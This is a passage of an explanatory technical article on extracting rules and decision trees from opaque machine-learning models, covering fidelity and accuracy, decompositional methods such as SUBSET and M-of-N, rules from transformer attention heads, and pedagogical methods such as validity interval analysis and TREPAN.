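# Rule extraction, oracle coaching and surrogate models: turning opaque models into rules and decision trees

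## How a transparent model is made from an opaque one

Rule extraction methods turn a predictive machine-learning model that people cannot read into rules or a decision tree that they can. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject and dates the first method to 1988. Closely related work is called oracle coaching, surrogate modelling, model compression or distillation. Most of these methods collect a trained model's outputs for many inputs, then fit a second model to those outputs.

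### Opaque and transparent models

A predictive model takes a description of a case, such as a loan applicant or a molecule, and returns an answer. The model is opaque when a person cannot follow how the description leads to the answer. The usual example is a neural network, which consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and sends the output to the next layer.

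Anyone with a neural network's file can print its weights, but this does not help much in understanding the network. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives three reasons. First, there are too many weights. A typical network at the time had hundreds or thousands, and the fairly small one trained on molecules in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) had 91,456. Second, the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others. Third, the concepts an expert would recognise tend to correspond to patterns across many units, so looking at one unit at a time reveals little. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, is opaque because nobody can keep hundreds of trees in mind together, even though each one is readable.

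A single small tree is the standard transparent model. A case starts at the top, each test sends it down one branch, and the end point it reaches (a leaf) carries the answer. Here is an invented tree with three leaves, for loan applications:

```
Missed a payment?
 ├─ yes → refuse
 └─ no  → Income above 30,000?
           ├─ yes → grant
           └─ no  → refuse
```

A rule list has the same content in the form of rules in a fixed order, where only the first rule that applies counts:

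1. If the applicant missed a payment, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is above 30,000, grant.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

The order carries part of the meaning. Someone who applied line 2 on its own would grant a loan to a well-paid applicant with a missed payment, whom the tree refuses. In a rule set no rule depends on its place, so each one has to state all its conditions:

- If the applicant missed a payment, refuse.
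- If the applicant missed no payment and income is above 30,000, grant.
- If the applicant missed no payment and income is 30,000 or less, refuse.

Each of these rules is one path from the top of the tree to a leaf, so exactly one of them applies to any applicant. In other rule sets, the rules can overlap. If the last rule were shortened to "if income is 30,000 or less, refuse", a low-paid applicant with a missed payment would match two rules, though both lead to refusal. When overlapping rules give different answers, the usual remedy, according to *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021), is to order the rules into a list, with a default answer for cases that no rule covers.

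The tests so far each use one feature, but an M-of-N test can use several, and it holds when at least M of its N conditions hold. A lender might ask for at least two of these: no missed payment, income above 30,000, two years in the same job. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, give the example 2-of-{a, not b, c}, which is the same as "(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)". A tree with one feature per test needs five tests to express it. The difference in length grows quickly, since a 5-of-10 test written out this way has 252 combinations. The compact version may not be as easy to read as its length suggests, and Craven and Shavlik counted an M-of-N test as N symbols, not one, when they measured the size of their trees.

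### The procedure

Most methods go through four steps.

1. Train an opaque model on examples with known answers, in the ordinary way.
2. Choose the query inputs, which are the cases that the opaque model will label.
3. Run the opaque model on each query input and record its answer. In this role the model is an oracle. The word means only that it answers queries; the answers can be wrong.
4. Fit a transparent model to the query inputs and the recorded answers.

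Arzamasov and colleagues write this as a short algorithm with three exchangeable parts: a learner for the opaque model, a learner for the transparent one, and a generator of new inputs. They list 21 earlier methods, published between 1994 and 2021, that differ mainly in the generator and sometimes in the kind of transparent model. In their own version, the transparent model also learns from the original examples with their true answers, but leaving those examples out gave almost the same results for decision trees. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), whose case study concerns gender bias in BERT-based language models, follows the same outline and treats the classifier as an oracle. It adds an estimate, based on learning theory, of how much training data and how many tests the tree needs.

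Step 4 is ordinary tree learning, and a small case shows how it goes. Suppose an oracle has labelled ten applicants. Five missed a payment, and the oracle refuses all of them, though three earn above 30,000. Of the other five, four earn above 30,000 and get "grant"; one earns less and gets "refuse". C4.5, a widely used tree learner that Craven describes, measures how mixed a group S is by

$$\text{info}(S) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

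where $p_j$ is the share of the group with answer j. The value is 0 when all answers are the same and 1 for an even split between two. For the ten applicants, with four grants and six refusals, it is 0.971. The gain of a test is the drop from that value to the average over the groups that the test creates, weighted by their size. (By default C4.5 uses a minor variation on this, the gain ratio.)

Splitting on missed payments gives one group of five refusals (entropy 0) and one of four grants and a refusal (entropy 0.722). The average entropy is 0.361, so the gain is 0.610. Splitting on income gives one group of four grants and three refusals (entropy 0.985) and one of three refusals (entropy 0), for a gain of 0.281. The algorithm therefore splits on missed payments first. Income then separates the four grants from the refusal in the mixed group, and the algorithm stops with the three-leaf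 tree above.

This calculation does not depend on where the labels came from. The same code would run on labels from a bank's own records, but the tree would then model those records rather than the oracle's behaviour.

### Six choices that tell methods apart

- Access to the inside of the model. Decompositional extraction builds rules from a network's weights and units, and can do without steps 2 and 3. Pedagogical extraction uses the model's inputs and outputs alone. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also recognise an eclectic class, for methods that examine the units but write rules straight from inputs to outputs.
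- Query inputs. These can be the training inputs over again, artificial inputs, or production data, meaning the particular unlabelled cases for which somebody wants predictions.
- Kind of label. A hard label is a single predicted class; a soft label is the full set of predicted probabilities.
- Form of the result. Besides trees, lists, sets and M-of-N conditions there are oblique rules, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and fuzzy rules, with conditions such as "income is high". In distillation the result may be another network that nobody can read.
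- Purpose. Some people want to understand the opaque model, others want a transparent model to predict with.
- Measure of success. Fidelity and accuracy are the main ones. Most researchers add a count of rules, conditions or tests as a stand-in for readability, and some check consistency, that is, whether the rules still give the same predictions after the network has gone through a fresh training session.

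### Fidelity, accuracy and the link between them

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true answer. Fidelity is the share on which the transparent model gives the same answer as the opaque one. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes $h(x)$ for the true answer to input x, $f_N(x)$ for the network's answer and $f_R(x)$ for the answer of the extracted rules:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)]$$

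$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)]$$

Fidelity and accuracy are both measured on a test set, a collection of inputs not used in training. The test set matters as much for fidelity as for accuracy, because a tree that matches the network on the training inputs may not match it on new ones.

The two measures are loosely linked. Let $E_o$ be the oracle's error rate, $E_t$ the tree's error rate, and $D$ the rate at which the two disagree, which is 1 minus fidelity. Whenever the tree is wrong, either the oracle is also wrong, or the oracle is right and the tree disagrees with it, so $E_t$ is at most $E_o + D$.

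For the lower limit, take an input on which the oracle is wrong. Either the tree is wrong as well or the two disagree, which gives $E_o \leq E_t + D$. And wherever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, which gives $D \leq E_o + E_t$. Put together:

$$|E_o - D| \;\leq\; E_t \;\leq\; E_o + D$$

The argument holds for hard labels when all three rates are measured on the same inputs, regardless of how the tree was built.

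Now take an oracle with 90% accuracy and a tree with 85% fidelity. The oracle's error is 10% and the disagreement 15%, so the tree's error lies between 5% and 25%, and its accuracy between 75% and 95%. With two possible answers and 100 inputs, everything turns on where the 15 disagreements fall:

| | Worst case | Disagreements unrelated to the oracle's errors | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle right, tree agrees (tree right) | 75 | 76.5 | 85 |
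| Oracle right, tree disagrees (tree wrong) | 15 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Oracle wrong, tree agrees (tree wrong) | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Oracle wrong, tree disagrees (tree right) | 0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Accuracy of the tree | 75% | 78% | 95% |

The range is wide, and real results fall well inside it. One of the data sets in Craven and Shavlik contains 468 DNA sequences, and the task is to recognise promoters, the stretches where the reading of a gene begins. Their network reached 90.6% accuracy, and the tree they extracted had 85.7% fidelity, so the tree's accuracy had to lie between 76.3% and 95.1%. It was 87.6%. Many of the tree's departures from the network were correct. With two classes, exactly one model is right at each disagreement, so the averages imply that the tree was wrong on about 40 sequences that the network got right, but right on about 26 of the network's 44 errors.

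Johansson and colleagues extracted trees from networks on 25 two-class data sets. On average, the networks had 80.6% accuracy and the trees 77.9%, with a fidelity of 88.3%. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree, so the 11.7 points of disagreement split into about 7.2 where the network was right and 4.5 where the tree was. On six of the data sets, the tree was slightly more accurate than its network. High fidelity keeps a tree's accuracy close to its network's, but it doesn't make either accuracy high. On the haberman data set, the tree agreed with the network on 98.1% of inputs, and the tree's accuracy was 71.4% compared with the network's 71.3%.

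Fidelity and oracle accuracy don't show how often the tree agrees with the oracle on inputs the oracle gets wrong. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for extracting a rule list from a network, reports this figure separately because people often use explanations to understand a model's errors. In a two-class problem, this figure, combined with fidelity and oracle accuracy, determines the tree's accuracy.

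At 100% fidelity, the transparent model has exactly the same accuracy as the oracle because it repeats all the oracle's errors. According to Johansson and colleagues, methods that use the inside of a network often reach 100% fidelity by design, though the rules may be very complex. At lower fidelity, fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Zhou points out that when the oracle gets an input wrong, a rule can match the oracle or the correct answer, but not both.

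### Two reasons for doing it

Zhou distinguishes two goals that can be pursued with these same methods. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the network stays in use and the rules are meant to help people understand it. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the rules are the product and the network is a tool for getting them. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, Bewley restates the distinction for current work on explainable AI as a choice between keeping the opaque model and replacing it.

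Johansson and colleagues extracted a decision tree from the network with 91,456 weights to understand how the network makes its predictions. They had trained it on 12,665 molecules to predict which of them inhibit CYP2C19, an enzyme that helps the body process drugs. One rule in the tree is, in effect, that a molecule with a LogP (a measure of how it dissolves) of 1.2 or less does not inhibit the enzyme. A chemist can compare that rule with established chemistry and judge whether the network behaves sensibly for such molecules. The tree was less accurate than the network, 71.8% against 76.4%, but it was not intended for screening drugs.

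If the transparent model is needed for its own predictions, there has to be a reason to train the tree on the opaque model's answers instead of the original data. According to Johansson and colleagues, the approach assumes that a well-trained opaque model has smoothed out irregularities in the data, and that its answers are therefore a better guide to the underlying relationship than the raw examples. Labelled examples are also often scarce, while the opaque model, used as an oracle, can label as many generated inputs as needed.

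## Rule extraction from inside a neural network

Expert systems were programs that reasoned with if-then rules from human specialists, and users could ask for the rules behind a conclusion. Neural networks learned from examples instead, so users had no rules to inspect. Two papers from 1988 tried to supply them. In *Connectionist Expert Systems*, Gallant used a trained network as the knowledge base of a program, MACIE, that could justify its conclusions with if-then rules. In *Medical Diagnostic Expert System Based on PDP Model*, Saito and Nakano searched for combinations of inputs that made a network give a particular answer.

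According to Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, earlier researchers had studied what the units of particular networks represented, but their findings were specific to each network's domain, so people began looking for a more general form of knowledge, such as the rules of an expert system. The first extracted rules were hard to read. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, report that Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

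### The taxonomy of 1995

By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need sorting. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, warned that networks might not realise their full potential without some means of explanation. They compared the methods by five criteria:

- the form of the rules, for example yes-or-no conditions, fuzzy conditions or first-order logic;
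- translucency, or how far the method looks inside the network;
- the quality of the rules, which covers accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility;
- the computing time that extraction takes;
- portability, or whether the method works for different architectures and training procedures.

Translucency, the criterion later authors use most, divides methods into decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic. The origin of these names is less clear. El Mekkaoui and colleagues credit the three classes to the 1995 survey, whereas Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, credits "decompositional" to Craven and Shavlik. Craven's 1996 thesis uses the terms "local" and "global" instead. A local method finds rules for each unit and combines them, while a global method finds rules that go directly from the network's inputs to its outputs. Craven does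 describe the local approach as "decomposing" the network, so Al Iqbal may be crediting the idea rather than the word.

Craven's terms "local" and "global" are outdated, because in current work on explainable AI a local explanation covers a single prediction and a global one covers the whole model. The two classification schemes also don't match exactly. El Mekkaoui and colleagues equate "global" with pedagogical, but they classify Thrun's Validity Interval Analysis as eclectic because it uses the weights. Craven classified it as global because its rules connect inputs to outputs.

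### Rules for a single unit

Decompositional extraction starts with one unit. Let its inputs $x_i$ be 0 or 1, its weights $w_i$ and its bias $b$. The unit computes

$$\text{net} = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s \cdot \text{net}}}$$

where $a$ is the output, or activation, and $s$ sets how steep the curve is (normally 1). A positive net input pushes the activation towards 1, a negative one towards 0. Most decompositional methods treat the unit as a switch that is on when the net input is positive and off otherwise. Then the problem is to find all the conditions on the inputs that guarantee a positive sum.

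Take a unit with three inputs of weight 4 and a bias of −7:

| Inputs that are on | Net input | Activation, s = 1 | Activation, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

The unit comes on when at least two of the three inputs are on, which a single M-of-N rule can express. A method restricted to conjunctions, rules whose conditions must all hold, needs three rules: $x_1$ and $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_3$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The table also shows that the switch assumption can be rough. With two inputs on, the next layer receives only 0.731, not 1. Several researchers therefore train or retrain the network with a steeper curve, as in the last column.

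The signs of the weights simplify the search. Turning on an input with a positive weight can only help to turn the unit on, so no rule for "on" needs that input to be off. Likewise, no rule for "on" needs an input with a negative weight to be on. Each of n inputs can therefore appear in a rule in only one state or be left out, instead of appearing as on, as off or not at all, which reduces the number of possible conjunctions from $3^n$ to $2^n$. For 20 inputs, the number drops from about 3.5 billion to about 1 million.

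Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, built the KT algorithm on a search of this kind. KT looks for confirming rules, which guarantee that a concept holds, and disconfirming rules, which guarantee that it does not. It handles networks with one or several layers, and Fu tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Craven explains that Fu capped the number of conditions in a rule to keep the search manageable. With 20 inputs and a cap of four conditions, there are 6,196 conjunctions to try, counting the empty one. But with that cap, KT can't find a rule for a unit that activates only when ten inputs agree.

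### SUBSET

Towell and Shavlik thought such a cap hard to set in advance, since some of their problems called for long rules. Their own version of the search, SUBSET, limits the number of rules instead. For each hidden and output unit, it does the following:

1. Find sets of positively weighted inputs whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold (the bias with its sign reversed). Stop at a fixed maximum number of sets.
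2. For each of these, find the smallest sets of negatively weighted inputs that would cancel the surplus and turn the unit off again, also up to a maximum.
3. Write a rule: the unit is on if everything in the positive set is on and none of the cancelling sets is completely on.

A small network in Craven's thesis makes a good test case. Its output unit has five inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9. Three positive sets pass: $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$, each with a total of 10, and $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ with 14. The first two have a surplus of 1, so $x_5$, with its weight of −4, can cancel them, and their rules have to include "not $x_5$". The third has a surplus of 5, which $x_5$ can't cancel. That gives three rules:

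- $x_1$ and $x_2$ and not $x_5$
- $x_1$ and $x_3$ and not $x_5$
- $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$

The three rules can be combined into one, in which the unit is on when $x_1$ is on and at least two of {$x_2$, $x_3$, not $x_5$} hold. Towell and Shavlik kept finding such M-of-N patterns in SUBSET's output, which led them to a method that looks for M-of-N rules from the start.

### The M-of-N method

Their second algorithm, which has six steps, assumes that inputs with similar weights are interchangeable, so only the number of active inputs in a group matters.

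1. Cluster the links into each unit by weight. Start with every link in a group of its own and keep merging the two closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that make no difference. A group goes if no combination of its inputs could ever change whether the unit is on, or if switching it off changes nothing for any training example.
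4. Retrain the biases with all the weights frozen, because steps 1 to 3 may have shifted the point at which a unit comes on. During this step $s$ is at least 5.
5. Write each unit as a rule with a threshold and weighted counts.
6. Rewrite that rule without weights where possible.

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the method with a unit that has seven links. Clustering groups these into four weak links with an average weight of 1.1 and three strong links with an average weight of 6.1. The weak links contribute at most 4.4 in total, which can't change the outcome, so the algorithm removes them. This leaves the rule "2 of 3". The threshold must therefore lie between 10.5, the sum of one strong link and all the weak ones, and 12.2, the sum of two strong links.

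Step 6 matters when more than one group survives. In another of their examples, a unit is on if 5.1 times the number of true conditions among {B, C, D, E} plus 3.5 times the number among {X, Y, Z} exceeds 10. This happens when at least two conditions from the first group are true (10.2), one from the first and two from the second (12.1), or all three from the second (10.5). The weighted sum therefore becomes three rules that a person can check by counting true conditions. If the rewriting would take more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the weights.

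SUBSET's running time grows exponentially with the number of links per unit, while the M-of-N method's grows roughly with the cube. The M-of-N method depends on weights that fall into groups, which Towell and Shavlik had reason to expect because of how they built their networks. Instead of starting from random weights, they used a program named KBANN to translate rules from biology textbooks and papers into a network, with one unit per concept and equal, heavy weights for the conditions of each rule. Training then corrected the weights. Starting from rules also gave the hidden units names, which remained valid if training had not changed what a unit stood for. Towell and Shavlik looked at trained networks and judged the meanings usually stable.

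### What the two methods found in DNA

The tests used 106 DNA sequences for recognising promoters and 1,000 for finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene's DNA that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when it makes a protein. Before training, the biologists' rules did poorly. The promoter rules, for example, rejected every sequence.

| | SUBSET | M-of-N |
|---|---|---|
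| Fidelity, promoters | 87% | 99% |
| Fidelity, splice junctions | 86% | 93% |
| Agreement where the network is wrong, promoters | 24% | 10% |
| Agreement where the network is wrong, splice junctions | 38% | 31% |

Towell and Shavlik measured these figures on the training examples, so the figures probably overstate how well both methods work. For the M-of-N rules on promoters, they report 99% agreement with the network overall, 98% where the network is right and 10% where it is wrong. The overall figure is an average of the other two and can't exceed both, so at least one of the three can't be quite right.

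Accuracy on new sequences is the stronger evidence. The M-of-N rules were as accurate as the networks on both problems, within the margin of chance, while SUBSET's rules were clearly less accurate. On promoters, the M-of-N rules also beat C4.5 and two other methods that learn rules without a network. The rule sets differed even more in size. SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The M-of-N method extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 links.

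Those nine rules are not easy to read. Five of them still contain weights, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky". A biologist could still learn something from them. The original theory required the DNA strand to have a particular overall shape in addition to two binding sites, but the trained network no longer required that shape. The extracted rules also accept an imperfect match at the binding sites, whereas the textbook rules required every position to match.

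Towell and Shavlik offer two explanations for why rules extracted from a network do better than rules learned without one. One is that a network can adjust a rule in very small steps, while programs that edit rules directly have to add or delete whole conditions. The other is that the task may suit M-of-N rules, because a promoter works if enough of several possible chemical bonds form. If the second explanation is right, the advantage would shrink on other kinds of problems, and C4.5 did as well as the extracted rules on splice junctions.

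They also used an artificial problem with a known answer, recognising cases where exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 rules of six conditions each with conjunctions, but only one rule with M-of-N conditions, "at least two and not at least three". They damaged the starting theory in 15 different ways. In seven cases the network could not fit its training data, and the extraction rarely recovered the right rule. In the other eight the M-of-N method found it exactly, usually from fewer examples than the network needed. This is probably because removing weak links also removes accidental patterns the network had picked up from its training data.

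### Objections to working unit by unit

Craven, who worked with Shavlik, thought that unit-by-unit methods assume too much about the network. Hidden units often have intermediate activations, so treating them as switches distorts their behavior. In an ordinary network, the hidden units have no names and concepts tend to be spread over many of them, so a correct rule for each unit explains little. The number of rules also tends to grow with the number of units, even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated.

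One response was to train the network so that extraction would be easier. Craven and Shavlik added a term to the training objective that pulls weights into clusters, which let them use the M-of-N method on networks that did not start from rules. Blasig pushed the weights towards −6, 0 and 6, so that each unit translates directly into a rule. Alexander and Mozer compared a unit's weights with templates that each correspond to a rule. For M-of-N rules, the number of templates to compare grows only with the square of the number of inputs. Craven objects to special training because if an ordinary network predicts best, people will want to understand that one, and a differently trained network may have learned something else. His own algorithm, TREPAN, learns a tree from the network's outputs without using its weights.

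### How hard exact extraction is

Golea (1996) made the difficulty of extraction a subject of its own in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*. Two parts of this difficulty can be shown in a few lines.

The first concerns the length of the result. Suppose a unit has 20 equally weighted inputs and comes on when at least ten are on. Consider an input with exactly ten on. Any correct conjunction that covers it must name all ten, since otherwise it would also cover a case with only nine. But a conjunction that names those ten covers no other case with exactly ten on. So every choice of ten inputs out of 20 needs its own conjunction, and there are

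$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

of them. No cleverer search could shorten the list, whereas the M-of-N version is one line.

The second difficulty is computing time, and allowing M-of-N rules doesn't remove it. Take any logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must hold. A network can represent the formula with one hidden unit for each clause and an output unit that turns on only when all the hidden units are on. An input that turns the output on exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether such formulas have solutions is the standard example of an NP-hard problem, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A fast procedure that always found the shortest exact set of conjunctions would be such a method, because the set would be empty exactly when the formula has no solution.

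Checking rules that have already been extracted is hard for the same reason. The rule "the output is always off" is correct for this network only if the formula has no solution. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this checking problem. Both arguments concern the worst case, so they do not rule out extracting approximate rules, or exact ones when a trained network happens to be simple.

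Even exact rules may not make a model easy to reason about. Audemard and colleagues (2021) looked at nine kinds of question a computer might be asked about a classifier, some about explaining its decisions and others about verifying its behaviour. There are fast methods for answering all nine for decision trees, but none of the nine is tractable for rule lists, sets of overlapping conjunctions, or multilayer networks with yes-or-no inputs. Turning a network into a rule list therefore doesn't make these questions tractable, though a person may still find the list easier to read.

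### Networks with many layers

To get rules from inputs to outputs, a decompositional method has to substitute the rules of one layer into those of the next. This multiplies them. Suppose that every unit in a network is a "2 of 3" unit with its own three inputs. One such unit needs three conjunctions of two conditions each. If another layer feeds into it, each of the two conditions can come about in three ways, so there are $3 \times 3^2 = 27$ conjunctions. The count for each further layer is three times the square of the last:

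| Layers | Inputs | M-of-N rules, one per unit | Conjunctions from inputs to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 13 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 81 | 40 | 14,348,907 |

The 40 rules in the last row are short, but they refer to 39 hidden units, so a reader can understand the rules only if those units represent something recognisable.

Gallant and Thrun found ways to test a rule across all layers without writing rules for the hidden units. Gallant's method, as Craven describes it, fixes the inputs in the rule, lets the others take any allowed value and calculates the lowest and highest activation each unit could reach, layer by layer. If the output stays on over the whole range, the rule is valid. The test never accepts a wrong rule, but it misses some correct ones because it treats hidden units as independent. For example, suppose one hidden unit is on when $x_2$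 is on, another is on when $x_2$ is off, and the output is on when either unit is. The output is then always on, but the test cannot confirm the rule because each hidden unit has a range of 0 to 1, which allows for both being off. Thrun's Validity Interval Analysis also works backwards from the output and uses linear programming to narrow the ranges. This lets it confirm more rules, though it also treats units within a layer as independent.

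Another group of methods learns a decision tree for each unit instead of analysing its weights. Al Iqbal's HERETIC runs the training examples through the network and records each unit's inputs and outputs, from which C4.5 learns a tree for that unit. HERETIC then turns the trees into rules, substitutes them layer by layer down to the original inputs and simplifies the result with a tool from circuit design. Al Iqbal admits that without this simplification the rules would be as incomprehensible as the network. He classes the method as eclectic because it works on individual units but learns from examples. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class a very similar method, CRED, as decompositional.

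DeepRED extends CRED, which was designed for networks with one hidden layer, to networks with several. It first describes the output using conditions on the activations in the last hidden layer. It then learns trees that predict each of those conditions from the layer before, and repeats this step back to the inputs. Pruning unimportant inputs beforehand reduces the work. REM-D, a later variant, uses a newer tree learner and merges rules as soon as it has them, instead of storing the rules for all layers until the end. El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that the running time of both DeepRED and REM-D can still grow exponentially with the depth of the network and the size of the training set.

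ECLAIRE avoids that exponential growth by learning rules that lead from each hidden layer straight to the network's answer, instead of chaining rules from layer to layer. It then restates the rules' conditions in terms of the inputs. *NN2Rules* instead aims for a rule list with 100% fidelity. It also accepts rectified linear units, which are common in modern networks and output zero for a negative net input and the net input itself otherwise. The older assumption that units act like switches does not fit them.

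### Rules from transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are far too large for any of these methods as they stand. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from one component at a time, using the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. At each token (a word or part of a word), a head collects information from that token and earlier ones, giving some more weight than others.

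Single units in such a model rarely have a clear meaning, so they worked with features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the activations at a given point as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They aimed to use a head's input features to explain when a feature in its output is active.

Two numbers, both computed from the head's weights, decide this. Let $d_k$ be a feature of an earlier token, $d_q$ a feature of the current one and $u$ the output feature:

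$$\text{attention score}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k, \qquad \text{value score}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

$W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the head's weight matrices. The attention score measures how strongly the current token attends to a token with feature k, and the value score measures how much that feature then raises the output. If both are positive, the result is a skip-gram rule in which k on an earlier token, followed by q on the current token, activates u. In one first-layer example, the output feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier in the text.

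If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the earlier token attracts attention and suppresses the output. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule and illustrate it with a model that predicts "English" after a Canadian city and the word "speaks", except when the city is Montreal. When promoting and suppressing tokens compete, the outcome can depend on which kind is more frequent, which gives a counting rule. Someone who looks only at texts that activate a feature would easily overlook both kinds of rule, because those texts lack the suppressing word.

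To find skip-gram rules, they paired 100 candidate features for the earlier token with 100 for the current one, giving 10,000 pairs per output feature. They ranked the pairs either by their scores or by their influence, measured on a small set of texts, and predicted that the output feature is active whenever at least one of the top pairs occurs. Each pair acts as a conjunction of two conditions, much like SUBSET's rules. They tested this method on 100 features from every head.

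About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules and were described less well. Absence rules appeared from the first layer on, but the paper is inconsistent about how many features have them: over a quarter in the abstract, over a third in the introduction and a majority in the results. It found only a few examples of counting rules.

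The test was fairly easy because the positive examples for each feature were the 100 texts that activated it most strongly, and the negative examples were texts that did not activate it at all. This left out weak activations, where a rule is most likely to fail. At 100 rules per feature, just the 100 sampled features of a single head require 10,000 rules. The rules predict whether a feature inside the model is active, not which word the model produces next, so their accuracy does not measure fidelity to the language model as a whole.

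## Rule extraction from a model's answers alone

Pedagogical extraction uses only the answers an opaque model gives to inputs, so the number of layers and weights makes no difference, and the model does not have to be a neural network. The difficulty is that the answers are evidence only about the inputs somebody has tried, but a rule covers every input that meets its conditions.

Saito and Nakano's 1988 program already had this problem. As Craven describes it, the program checked each candidate rule by running the network twice. For the rule "$x_1$ and not $x_2$ and not $x_3$", the first run has only $x_1$ on, and the network must predict the rule's class. The second run also has $x_2$ and $x_3$ on, and the network must give a different answer. If the network also requires $x_4$ to be off, the rule is too general, but the program accepts it because $x_4$ is off in both runs.

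### Proofs instead of spot checks

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun replaced such checks with proofs. His validity interval analysis gives each unit an interval in which its activation must lie. To prove that all inputs within certain ranges belong to class C, it assumes that one of them does not, then narrows the intervals layer by layer, forwards and backwards. If this leaves some unit with no possible activation, no such input exists and the rule holds.

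A small network shows why working backwards helps. It has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two hidden units and an output unit, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$h_1 = \sigma(10x - 5), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(5 - 10x), \qquad \text{output} = \sigma(10h_1 + 10h_2 - 3)$$

The two hidden activations always add up to 1, so the output is always 0.999. Gallant's test, which only works forwards, cannot confirm this. Thrun's analysis starts by assuming that the output is 0.5 or less.

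1. The net input of the output unit is then at most 0, so $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 0.3, and neither hidden unit can exceed 0.3.
2. For $h_1$ to stay below 0.3, $x$ must be at most 0.415.
3. For $h_2$ to stay below 0.3, $x$ must be at least 0.585.

No value of $x$ meets both conditions, so the output is always on. In larger networks, linear programming does the narrowing. It is a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows.

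To find rules, Thrun started from a single input and widened the range of each feature in small steps for as long as the proof still succeeded. He tried this on a network that calculates the position of the tip of a five-jointed robot arm. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Under one rule, a position is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5 degrees and the third is at most 27.3 degrees. This rule covers 17.1% of all positions and uses only two of the ten possible limits.

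Most rules were much narrower. The first ten covered 30.2% of the positions and the first 100 covered 47.8%. Even 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because each rule describes a box and the border between safe and unsafe positions is curved. Thrun also reported that 11 rules covered more than half of the space, which does not fit these figures. He wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

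Although the proofs use the weights, Zilke lists the method as pedagogical in an overview of the field.

### From searching to learning

Saito and Nakano, like Thrun, proposed rules one at a time and tested each. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, instead treated extraction as a learning problem, in which an ordinary learning algorithm can query the trained network and generalise from its answers. They described one algorithm for conjunctions and one for M-of-N rules, and reported that both were more efficient than searching. *Understanding the data*, an overview of such techniques, calls the method REAL, for "Rule Extraction As Learning".

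Craven and Shavlik then applied the idea to decision trees. Their algorithm TREPAN, published in the proceedings of the 1995 NIPS conference, became a standard point of comparison for later methods. Craven explains that the name also stands for "Trees parroting networks". It works as follows:

1. Replace the label of every training example with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf, and put that leaf in a queue.
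3. Take the leaf with the highest priority out of the queue.
4. Choose a test for it, using the training examples that reach it and newly generated inputs, which the network labels.
5. Add a new leaf for each outcome of the test. If the network gives nearly all inputs at a new leaf the same answer, leave it as it is. Otherwise put it in the queue.
6. Go back to step 3, unless the queue is empty or the tree has reached its maximum size.

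### New inputs at every node

An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as the tree grows. With 273 training examples and tests that split each group in half, the learner has only about 17 examples in each group for choosing the next test after four levels. TREPAN generates inputs until the training examples that reach the node and the generated inputs together meet a minimum, which was 1,000 in the experiments.

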